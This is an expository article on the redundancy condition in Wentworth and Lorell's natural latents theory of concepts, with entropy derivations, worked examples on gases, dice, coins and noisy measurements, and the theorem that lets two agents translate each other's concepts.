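# The redundancy condition in Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents framework

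## What the redundancy condition requires

The redundancy condition is one of two tests that define a natural latent. Natural latents are part of a mathematical theory of concepts that the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have developed since 2023. The theory concerns models that explain data with a hidden variable, as a doctor explains a fever and a cough by an infection. Many hidden variables can account for the same data equally well. The redundancy condition allows such a variable to contain only information that an observer could recover from any one of several separate parts of the data.

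In a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, temperature approximately satisfies the redundancy condition over the regions of the gas. Someone who measures the molecules in one small region can estimate the temperature of the whole gas very precisely, and someone who measures a region on the far side will get nearly the same figure. The position of a particular molecule doesn't satisfy the condition, because it can be determined only from the region around that molecule. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the gas as a standard example because temperature also satisfies their other condition: once an observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one region doesn't help predict the detailed state of another.

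### Observables, latents and bits

The observables, X₁ to Xₙ, are the parts of the data over which a modeller tests a variable. In the gas, they are the detailed states of well-separated regions. A latent, Λ, is a variable that the modeller adds to the observables, defined by a probability distribution over its values given the observables, P[Λ | X]. Wentworth and Lorell set out this definition in their December 2023 post, *Natural Latents: The Math*. The observables can determine the latent exactly, as the gas's state determines its average energy. They can also leave it quite uncertain. For a die of unknown bias, the latent "bias" is defined by the distribution over the biases that remain plausible after a given series of rolls.

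In a toy example, two observables, X and Y, each take a whole-number value from 1 to 10. Either both are 5 or less, or both are 6 or more. These two blocks are equally likely, and within each block all 25 pairs of values are equally likely, so each of the 50 possible pairs has probability 1/50.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. X has ten equally likely values, so H(X) is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If Y is 4, X must lie between 1 and 5, which leaves log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the difference between H(X) and H(X | Y), which here is 3.32 − 2.32 = 1 bit. It is the same if X and Y are swapped. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Λ), is how much someone who already knows Λ would still learn about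 one variable from the other, on average. When Λ is the label of the block, "low" or "high", this is 0 bits. Given "low", Y is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 whatever X is.

### The two conditions

The mediation condition requires the observables to be independent of one another given the latent:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]

With two observables, the error on this condition is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. In the usual die example, the rolls are independent once the bias is fixed, so the bias mediates between them.

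For the redundancy condition, Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a "redund" over the observables if functions f₁, …, fₙ exist such that

Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

Each observable alone, in other words, fixes the value of the latent. Hardly anything in nature meets that standard exactly, so they relax it to

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

When the redundancy condition holds, someone who sees only part i has, on average, at most ε bits of uncertainty left about the latent's value. The bound must hold for every part separately, so a single uninformative part is enough to violate it. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a photograph of a bicycle. If the observables are small patches of the picture of the bike, the bike's colour is a redund insofar as it can be determined from any one patch.

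The two illustrations also show that a latent can satisfy one condition without the other. One roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias is not a redund over single rolls, although it mediates between them perfectly. The bicycle's colour is a redund over patches of a photograph, but if the patches also share lighting and texture, colour alone does not make them independent. Both results depend on how the modeller divides the data, because a latent is redundant only over a particular set of observables.

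The relaxed condition uses an entropy because Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in all their conditions the same way. They write each condition as a factorisation of the joint distribution and take its error to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the true distribution is from the factorised one. For redundancy, the factorisation treats Λ and a second copy of Λ as independent given Xᵢ, which is possible only if Xᵢ determines the value of Λ. The true probability of drawing a value x together with two matching copies of λ is P[x] P[λ | x], while the factorised form gives P[x] P[λ | x]². The logarithm of their ratio is −log₂ P[λ | x], and its average is H(Λ | Xᵢ). Mediation and redundancy errors are therefore in the same units and can be added in a proof.

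### All the shared information, and only that

Four candidate latents for the toy case fare as follows.

| Latent | Its entropy | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The block label | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The value of X | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| The whole pair (X, Y) | 5.64 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

The constant satisfies redundancy trivially, because its value never changes and so is known without observing X or Y. It explains none of the 1 bit that X and Y share, so the mediation error is the full 1 bit. Redundancy alone is therefore not evidence that a latent is worth including in a model.

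At the other extreme, a latent that records the whole pair mediates, because X and Y are independent given the latent. But X alone only narrows Y down to five values, which leaves log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the latent. A latent that records only X also fails the redundancy condition. X determines it exactly, but Y leaves the same 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and the condition must hold for both variables.

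The block label passes both tests. An observer can determine it from either X or Y alone by checking whether the value is above 5, and X and Y are independent given the label.

A common gloss on the pair of conditions is that mediation captures all the shared information and redundancy captures only shared information. For two observables and exact conditions, the gloss becomes an inequality:

H(redund) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ H(mediator)

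If X and Y each contain a complete copy of Λ, then they share at least H(Λ) bits, which gives the left-hand side. The right-hand side holds because all the information Y gives about X passes through the mediator, which cannot carry more bits than its own entropy. A latent that meets both conditions exactly must therefore have an entropy equal to the shared information. In this case that is 1 bit, which is the entropy of the block label.

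The same is true of the gas. Suppose the latent is a single bit that records whether the temperature is above 50 °C. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that either of two regions reveals this bit, so it is a redund. But it contains too little information to mediate between them, because two regions at 80 °C have more in common than being above 50 °C. The complete microscopic state of one region does mediate between that region and any other, but it is not a redund, because it includes details about individual molecules that can't be determined from the other region.

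### Why the condition needs an ε

If Λ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. A non-constant exact redund therefore requires the observables to satisfy a rule that always holds. In the toy case, the rule is that X and Y lie in the same half of the range.

If Y lands in the wrong half one time in a hundred, X and Y still share about 0.92 bits, so their statistical dependence has hardly weakened. But all 100 pairs are now possible, so f₁(x) would have to equal f₂(y) for every x and every y. This holds only if both functions equal the same constant, so no informative exact redund remains.

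The approximate condition works much better here. If Λ is the half that contains X, then X determines Λ exactly, Y leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and Λ still mediates perfectly between X and Y.

Real gases satisfy the condition only approximately. A small region could by chance hold unusually fast molecules, so two regions are not certain to give the same temperature, though they almost always will after sensible rounding. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate. A claim that a concept is redundant therefore means little unless it comes with both ε and the latent's entropy. An error of half a bit is minor for a latent with twenty bits of entropy, but it is half the entropy of the one-bit block label.

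### Where the condition came from

The redundancy condition grew out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explained to Daniel Filan in episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022). The hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind in the same environment converge on roughly the same concepts, and that these are mostly the concepts humans use. Wentworth also proposed that the concepts come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance, and that any small piece of the world contains little of this information. He argued that if the hypothesis is right, researchers with the right mathematics should be able to look inside a neural network and find representations of these concepts.

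Wentworth's work on redundancy grew out of an earlier result about distance, which he called the telephone theorem. According to the theorem, when information passes through many layers of a system in turn, only what every layer conserves almost perfectly survives. An observer could compute this conserved information from each layer separately, so it is redundant across the layers. Wentworth built on this in a 2022 post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. One of the post's examples of a good abstraction is the rotation speed of a gear, because an observer could estimate it from any little patch of the metal and then use it to predict the motion of the other patches. Another is "pencil", because a person can learn what pencils are made of from many different pencils and apply the knowledge to many more.

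The post made this precise with a procedure that starts with a value for every variable, discards one value, draws a replacement from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this with another variable many times. The redundant information is whatever survives. In the toy case, starting from X = 3 and Y = 4, the first step discards the 3 and draws a new X from 1 to 5, and the next does the same for Y. The original numbers are soon lost, but the pair always stays in the low block. In the leaky version, each redraw has a one per cent chance of landing in the other half, so after a few hundred redraws almost no information about the starting block remains. Wentworth's example was a coin and a written record of how it fell. If the record is perfect, the outcome is preserved indefinitely, but if it is wrong a tenth of the time, nearly all information about the outcome is lost within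 a hundred steps.

According to the post, only the values of deterministic constraints between the variables survive indefinitely. These constraints take the form f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the equation that underlies the 2025 definition. Wentworth aimed for "physics-level rigor" in the supporting proofs, took infinite limits informally, and expected subtle errors that a more careful mathematician could fix.

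*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, distinguished two claims that tend to be conflated in this history. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. What the reviewers named the Redundant Information Hypothesis is that redundancy of this kind is the correct mathematical description of those abstractions. Minds could well converge on shared concepts even if some other formula describes them.

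The early versions lacked an adequate treatment of approximation, and supplying one was the main advance of *Natural Latents: The Math*. It replaced the endless resampling with two conditions, "mediation" (which Wentworth and Lorell had elsewhere called "independence") and "insensitivity", each with an error in bits. For two observables, insensitivity meant that both give the same information about the latent. For more than two, it meant that ignoring any one of them loses almost no information about the latent, which is weaker than requiring each to suffice alone. By March 2024 they were calling insensitivity "redundancy".

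The word "redund" is used for the stricter form in the 2025 paper, which requires each observable to determine the latent's value. The 2023 form allowed the latent to remain somewhat random even given all the data. In their introduction to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that the looser form had given them "much less conceptually satisfying" guarantees that one agent's concepts would carry over into another's.

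## How to test a latent for redundancy

To test a latent for redundancy, a modeller needs a joint distribution over the observables and the latent's distribution given them. The modeller divides the data into observables, chooses a version of the condition, and computes the error in bits for each observable. If the error is too large, grouping the data into bigger observables or making the latent coarser may help. Any of these steps can change the result, so a claim of redundancy should state the division, the version of the condition, and ε.

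### Dividing the data into observables

Each part must contain enough data to reveal the latent. A single flip of a coin doesn't reveal its bias, and neither does a single roll of a die, so the bias fails the redundancy condition in both cases. In their March 2024 post on the concepts behind the theory, Wentworth and Lorell argue that no natural latent exists over three flips of a coin of unknown bias, even approximately. Any latent that a single flip determines can take at most two values, so it is either a constant or equivalent to the outcome of that flip. A constant leaves the flips correlated, and the outcome of one flip can't be worked out from the other two.

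With 1,000 coin flips, the usual fix is to treat the first 500 as one observable and the last 500 as another. Either half gives a decent estimate of the bias, and the halves are independent given the bias. The same post applies this method to the general properties of dogs. A single dog is a poor observable, since it might have three legs, but two random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs will give nearly the same estimate of how many legs dogs usually have.

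The parts also need to be far enough apart. The Ising model, a toy model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. If every magnet is its own observable, neighbours share information that the overall direction of the grid doesn't explain, so mediation fails. Using large, well-separated chunks as the observables avoids this. When the alignment is strong, you can read the overall direction from any one chunk, and the chunks are roughly independent given that direction. Many different choices of chunks lead to the same latent.

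When there are many observables, Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper recommends grouping them, because the error bounds in its theorems get worse as the number of observables grows. Two or three groups are usually enough. But a latent that passes the redundancy test on the groups may still fail it on the individual observables.

### Three versions of the error

Let X₋ᵢ stand for all the observables except Xᵢ. The three versions of the condition measure the error for part i as follows:

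- Weak: I(Λ; Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ), the information that part i adds about the latent for someone who already has all the other parts.
- Strong: I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ), the information that all the other parts add for someone who has only part i.
- Deterministic: H(Λ | Xᵢ), all the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing part i.

In each case, ε must be at least the largest error for any part. The largest weak error never exceeds the largest strong error, because leaving out one observable still leaves at least one other. With two observables, X₋₁ is X₂, so the weak and strong versions are the same test.

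For discrete variables, an identity connects the strong and deterministic errors:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) = I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) + H(Λ | X)

Any uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing part i is either removed by the rest of the data or not removed by any of the data. Suppose the latent is the block label from the toy case plus the result of an unrelated coin flip. The strong error is 0 bits because Y adds no information about the latent once X is known. The deterministic error is 1 bit because neither X nor Y reveals the coin flip.

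Wentworth and Lorell have used all three versions. The general definition in their December 2023 post uses the weak one. In June 2024, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adopted the strong version, on the grounds that the weak one gives poor quantitative bounds. A month later, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* required each of two batches of data to determine the latent, which made the proofs much shorter and the bounds tighter. The September 2025 paper uses the deterministic version for any number of observables.

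Only the deterministic version guarantees that an observer can recover a natural latent from a single part, though summaries of the theory often describe natural latents in general this way. Under the strong version, a single part only has to be as informative as the whole dataset, which may leave the latent uncertain. Under the weak version, a single part may reveal almost nothing. Wentworth has said in a comment that neither the weak nor the strong version is right for most everyday concepts. For example, nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so strong redundancy over atoms is too strict. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because a dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom.

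### Twenty-four noisy measurements

The choice of version matters a great deal in a numerical test from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. The latent θ is standard normal, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, Xᵢ = θ + 0.5Zᵢ, with independent standard normal noise Zᵢ. θ mediates perfectly because only the independent noise remains once θ is known.

The redundancy errors follow from the precision of the estimate of θ, which is one divided by its variance. Before any measurement, the precision is 1. The noise has variance 0.25, so each measurement adds 4, and k measurements bring the precision to 1 + 4k. Those k measurements carry ½ log₂(1 + 4k) bits about θ. All 24 carry ½ log₂ 97, or 3.300 bits. The error is 3.300 bits minus the information the observer has about θ.

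| Test | Data the observer has | Information about θ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, single measurements | 23 measurements | 3.270 bits | ½ log₂(97/93) ≈ 0.030 bits |
| Strong, single measurements | 1 measurement | 1.161 bits | ½ log₂(97/5) ≈ 2.139 bits |
| Two blocks of 12 | 12 measurements | 2.807 bits | ½ log₂(97/49) ≈ 0.493 bits |

For single measurements, the post reports an error of 0.030 bits on the weak test, so θ is almost perfectly redundant by that test. θ does badly on the strong test, with an error of 2.139 bits, since one measurement misses about two thirds of what the full set reveals. The post still treats θ as an approximate natural latent in this system, which is generous given an error that large.

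Grouping the measurements into two blocks of 12 cuts the strong error from 2.139 to about 0.49 bits. The post doesn't give a figure for blocks, but this one follows from the same formula. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the error further, because with m measurements in each block it is ½ log₂[(1 + 8m)/(1 + 4m)], which rises towards half a bit as m grows.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post, explains this with two equally long runs of a biased die. Someone who has one run doubles their sample by seeing the other, which halves the variance of their estimate. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information per free parameter, however much data there was to begin with. A die whose six faces all have unknown probabilities has five free parameters, so the error approaches 2.5 bits.

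With 24,000 measurements, half a bit is a small part of the roughly 8.3 bits of information the data contain about θ. But the error never goes to zero, so anyone who needs a small absolute ε has to change the latent.

### Taking a parameter to reasonable precision

The remaining half bit is in the last digits of the parameter. However long the two blocks are, each still settles some digits that the other leaves slightly uncertain. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore claims only that an observer can estimate a die's bias "to reasonable precision" from either of two runs of 1,000 rolls. The deterministic version needs this qualification because no finite amount of data can fix every digit of a real number.

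Coarsening θ to its sign gives a latent with one bit of entropy. A block of 12 measurements leaves about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the sign, nearly all of it from cases where θ is close to zero. With 1,200 measurements per block, this error falls to about 0.015 bits, so more data drives it towards zero when the level of precision is fixed.

Dropping digits from the latent makes it easier to recover from one block, but increases the mediation error because the latent explains less of what the blocks have in common. Two blocks of 12 share about 2.31 bits, and the sign can account for at most 1 bit of this, so at least 1.31 bits remain unexplained. The modeller needs a level of precision that keeps both errors tolerable, and sometimes no such level exists.

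For two observables, an identity that *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives is a handy check on the arithmetic:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. For θ and the two blocks of 12, the right-hand side is 3.300 − 2.315 + 0 = 0.985 bits, which is twice 0.493 up to rounding. The identity holds for any distribution and any latent.

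### Coin medians

Wentworth and Lorell worked through a discrete case in December 2023 and used it again in the 2025 paper. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The latent is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often. The first batch determines the latent exactly, so the only error to compute is the uncertainty about it given only the second batch.

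Only the number of heads in the second batch matters. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each count gives a probability that the first batch had a majority of heads, and the entropy is calculated from that probability. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority too, and the entropy is close to 0. If it has 500, the median of the first is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the entropy is 1 bit. The average over all the counts is 0.058 bits.

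A rough estimate gives nearly the same answer. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time and leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The median easily passes the redundancy test, but it isn't a natural latent over the batches because it doesn't mediate between them. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but the median shows only that most flips were heads. The batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median contains just one bit.

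### The trap of exact averages

The exact frequencies of a die's faces don't work as well as its underlying bias, even though the two are nearly equal over many rolls. Wentworth and Lorell's December 2023 post shows that the exact frequencies fail both the independence and redundancy conditions. Anyone who knows these frequencies and all but one of the rolls can work out the remaining roll by counting faces, so the rolls are not independent given the latent. Redundancy fails because the last roll adds its entire outcome to what the others reveal about the latent.

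For 1,000 flips of a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the weak error is about 0.72 bits for the exact frequency of heads and about 0.0007 bits for the bias itself. Grouping the flips into batches increases the frequency's error. With two batches of 1,000 flips, the overall frequency and one batch together determine the exact number of heads in the other, which is about 6 bits of information that the first batch doesn't contain.

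The frequency and the bias differ only in their last digits, but the frequency's last digits encode details of individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by drawing the bias at random from its distribution given the rolls, which fills the last digits with noise. Coarse rounding also largely removes the problem. They warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to arise from this issue.

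### Do only universal generalisations pass?

A reader of the December 2023 post worried that the condition allows only rules without exceptions. For example, social scientists find that women are on average nicer than men, but nobody could learn this from meeting one woman and one man. If a latent must show up in every observation, the condition seems to exclude statistical differences of this kind.

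Wentworth replied that the condition applies to the average, and individuals can vary widely. In a large sample with roughly equal numbers of men and women, the average niceness of each group barely changes when any one person is removed, which is all that weak redundancy requires. Wentworth conceded that the strongest version, applied to individual people, would require something like a universal generalisation. In return, that version gives much tighter bounds.

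The objection therefore holds for strong redundancy over individuals, but not for large groups. Given two random samples of several thousand people, either one is enough to estimate the difference in averages to reasonable precision. The latent should be the difference in the population, or a rounded version of it, because the exact sample average would have the same problem as the exact frequencies of the die.

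### Finding a candidate

All of these tests start from a latent that someone has already thought of. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also shows how to construct one from the distribution of the observables alone. For each i, the procedure draws a new value X′ᵢ from the distribution of Xᵢ given all the other original observables. The new values together make up the latent X′:

P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ]

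This procedure redraws all the variables once, simultaneously, whereas Wentworth's 2022 procedure redrew one variable at a time over many rounds. For example, with three sets of 500 die rolls, we redraw the first set by drawing a plausible bias given the 1,000 original rolls in sets two and three, then generating 500 new rolls with that bias. We redraw the other two sets the same way, drawing a new bias for each.

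If a strongly redundant natural latent exists, each observable is roughly a copy of it plus private noise. Redrawing replaces the noise and keeps the copy. In the toy case, the new pair keeps only the block label from the original. Its strong error is 0 bits, but its deterministic error is log₂ 25, about 4.64 bits, because 25 new pairs are equally likely for any value of X or Y. X′ is therefore a candidate only for the strong test.

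The post proves that the mediation error of X′ is never larger than its strong redundancy error, so only redundancy needs checking. It also proves that if some latent over three or more observables has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The proof of this bound doesn't cover two observables, though Wentworth and Lorell expected that a better proof would, probably with smaller multipliers.

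In the test with 24 measurements, X′ did about as well as θ. Its strong error was 2.131 bits, against 2.139 for θ, and its mediation error was 0.001 bits, against zero. The weak error was 0.030 bits for both latents after rounding. The guarantee also implies that no latent over these single measurements can have 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits, so a perfect mediator must have a strong redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. This bound is fairly weak because it doesn't rule out any error between 0.30 and 2.13 bits.

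The theorem concerns redrawing the observables. A separate 2025 claim, about redrawing the latent, was wrong as first published. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaced it with a result that uses a different measure of error.

In comments on the June 2024 post, Wentworth said that researchers would rarely use resampling to find latents in practice. They would typically find a promising signal inside a model by whatever method worked, then check it against the two conditions. Resampling is useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for instance when someone designs a toy environment and wants to know its natural latents before training a system in it. A reader asked whether to check a large language model such as Llama by running statistical tests on sampled data or by analyzing the model's mechanism. Wentworth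 called this "a big open question".

The modeller can also search by fixing the latent's entropy and maximising Σᵢ I(Λ; Xᵢ), the sum of the information it shares with each observable. The deterministic redundancy errors add up to nH(Λ) − Σᵢ I(Λ; Xᵢ), so a larger sum means a smaller total error. If the latent is a function of the data, any increase in the sum also reduces the mediation error by the same amount. Repeating the search at different entropies traces out the trade-off between the two conditions. But the total error can be low even when one observable reveals almost nothing about the latent, so the modeller still has to check the redundancy error for each observable.

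## What redundancy proves when combined with mediation

A constant passes the redundancy test, so passing it proves little by itself. Combining redundancy with mediation gives a stronger result, the theorem that any mediator determines any redund over the same observables. Suppose that the observables are independent given Λ, and that each observable alone determines Λ′. Then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′, even if the two latents come from people who have never communicated. Most of the main results in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper follow from this theorem.

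### Any mediator determines any redund

Suppose Λ is a mediator between two observables, X₁ and X₂. Once you know Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, so Λ must contain any information present in both. A redund is present in both, so Λ must contain it too. In the toy case with two blocks, the value of X is a mediator and the block label is a redund. As expected, the label can be determined from X.

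The approximate version needs three errors. Let ε_med be I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mediation error of Λ. Let ε₁ be H(Λ′ | X₁) and ε₂ be H(Λ′ | X₂), the redundancy errors of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but for two observables a few lines of entropy algebra give the same bound:

1. H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)
2. H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₁) = ε₁
3. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)
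4. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₂) = ε₂

Line 1 starts with someone who knows the mediator, and splits their uncertainty about the redund into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave. Line 2 bounds the part it would leave, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. Line 3 bounds the part X₁ would remove. The pair (Λ′, X₂) shares at least as much information with X₁ as Λ′ does alone, and the chain rule splits that information into the mediation error and a remainder. Line 4 bounds the remainder, since nobody can learn more about Λ′ than they were uncertain of. Adding everything up gives

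H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

The proof uses only two observables. If there are more, you can apply it to whichever pair gives the smallest total.

For the coin medians, Λ is the bias of the coin and Λ′ is the median of the first 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly, so ε_med is zero, and ε_red is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, but the first batch determines its own median exactly, so ε₁ is zero. With ε₂ = 0.058 bits, the bound falls to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation of the uncertainty gives about 0.041 bits, so the sharper bound is reasonably tight here.

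### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redund, since as a mediator it determines every other redund. "Smallest" means that every other mediator contains all the information in the natural latent, which is a stronger condition than the natural latent having the lowest entropy.

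In the gas, the complete microscopic state of one region is a mediator, so it must determine the temperature, at least approximately. The temperature must determine any redund, such as a bit recording whether the gas is above 50 °C. Both results are obvious for a gas, but the theorem also applies to mediators and redunds that nobody has thought of yet.

Two natural latents A and B over the same observables determine each other, so they contain the same information under different labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, the entropy of A given B is at most B's mediation error plus twice A's redundancy error, and the same bound holds with A and B swapped.

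*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post, identifies the entropy of the largest exact redund with a quantity that Gács and Körner defined in 1973. Wyner's common information, from 1975, is the least information about the data that an exact mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only if both quantities equal the mutual information, which usually lies strictly between them. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong a tenth of the time, the largest redund has 0 bits of entropy, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the smallest mediator carries 0.87 bits about the data.

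### Translating between two agents

In Wentworth and Lorell's main application, two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses.

It's enough for Alice's latent to be redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines every redund, including hers.

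Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's latent to be a function of every possible mediator. Bob could use X₁ as his latent. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once you know X₁, you have nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

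The argument that redundancy is necessary depends on a guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob might use. It could be a function of the one he does use without being redundant. The theorem also has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of anything Bob might choose but explains nothing.

The result still holds, with little error, when redundancy is only approximate. If Alice's latent has at most ε bits of entropy given every exact mediator, then its redundancy error is at most ε. Conversely, if its redundancy error is ε, then it has at most 2ε bits of entropy given every exact mediator. This argument requires the deterministic version of redundancy because it depends on how much uncertainty about Alice's latent remains given X₁ alone.

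*A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates translation with a field of tulips and sunflowers. Alice sorts the plants into tulips and sunflowers by height and colour. Bob calls his two categories "Snarks" and "Boojums", and draws the boundaries at slightly different heights and wavelengths. Both models predict the data well, so "tulip" translates to "Snark" up to a small error. The guide stresses that these categories are natural only for this set of plants. If someone painted all the tulips blue, both models would have to change.

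The guarantee holds in only one direction unless both latents are natural. Bob's latent might include the position of every leaf, which Alice couldn't recover from "tulip". Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the one-way guarantee to make their concepts last. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and its concept is a natural latent over them, any later theory whose latents fully explain how those parts interact must contain enough information to recover the old concept.

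### What this gives the natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a set of conditions under which two minds' concepts must match. These conditions require fairly little of Bob, who can use any latent that explains the interaction between the observables. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a way to relate a neural network's internal model to a human's. He accepts that the two models could in principle be totally different, though he doesn't expect this.

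The 2025 paper offers only informal reasons to think that real learners might use natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from keeping the smallest mediator, since anything larger wastes capacity. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail benefits from tracking information that many inputs repeat, and the largest redund is all of that information. Neither argument is a theorem about training or evolution, and both depend on a natural latent existing for the data in question.

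Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This is general support for the hypothesis, but nobody measured mediation or redundancy errors in these cases, so the shared concepts might not be natural latents.

Even when the theorem applies, the translation may be infeasible to compute, a problem Chan, Lang and Jenner raised in their 2023 review. Some one-to-one functions used in cryptography are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is the result of applying such a function to Alice's, then the entropy of hers given his is zero bits, yet no realistic amount of computing would recover hers from his. An interpretability researcher who hopes to read human concepts out of a network needs a translation that is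 feasible to compute, but the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists.

### Dividing the data the same way

Alice and Bob need only two observables in common, divided in the same way, and can disagree about the rest of the world. The result depends heavily on this shared division.

The 2023 review uses a pair of particles, either both on the left or both on the right, to show that whether something is a redund depends on the choice of variables. Suppose Alice records the position of each particle. Either position is enough to determine the side, so the side is a redund. Suppose Bob instead records the midpoint between the particles and their separation. The midpoint determines the side, but the separation gives no information about it if the particles are arranged the same way on both sides. In that case, the side is not a redund for Bob, although his two numbers contain exactly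 the same information as Alice's and physicists routinely use both descriptions.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. Sensors occupy particular places, and a variable that mixes the states of five distant regions is an odd starting point for any agent. This argument is plausible for cameras or thermometers but less convincing for variables like a midpoint, which are also simple and useful.

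Other approaches face the same difficulty. In *Condensation* (November 2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which Demski considers similar to natural latents in its goals and methods. *Condensation and relevance* explains that both theories are attempts to derive shared abstract concepts from the assumption that two agents agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

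### When predictions are only nearly the same

The translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to have exactly the same distribution over the observables, which no two real agents have. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which gives a counterexample where the agents' distributions differ by only a few bits but their natural latents differ by more than a few bits.

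A communication channel takes a million-bit input, X₁, and produces a million-bit output, X₂. It either copies the input perfectly or produces random output unrelated to the input. Alice is almost certain that it copies, and gives random output a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Bob is almost certain that the output is random, and gives copying the same probability.

| | Alice | Bob |
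|---|---|---|
| Natural latent | The input, X₁ | A constant |
| Its entropy | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Mediation error | 0 bits | about 2⁻³⁰ bits |
| Redundancy error | about 2⁻³⁰ bits | 0 bits |

Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The only error in Alice's comes from the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output fails to reveal a million bits of input, which contributes roughly 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits. Bob's latent is a constant, so conditioning on it doesn't remove the slight correlation left in his distribution.

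The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, even though Alice's and Bob's natural latents differ by a million bits. Nearly every outcome that Alice expects has a matching input and output, and Bob gives each such outcome about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that Alice does. The same factor applies in reverse to the outcomes that Bob expects.

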